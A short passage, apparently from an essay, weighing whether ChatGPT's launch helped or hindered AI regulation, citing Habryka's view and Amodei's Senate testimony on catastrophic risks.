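ChatGPT's launch also alerted regulators to the risks of advanced AI, as TIME reported, a benefit no volunteer study could have matched. Habryka expected the opposite effect to be stronger because Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder to pass. So far the record is mixed. Amodei testified to the US Senate about catastrophic risks in July 2023, eight months after the launch. In November 2026 he was still proposing what a law on the most advanced models might contain.
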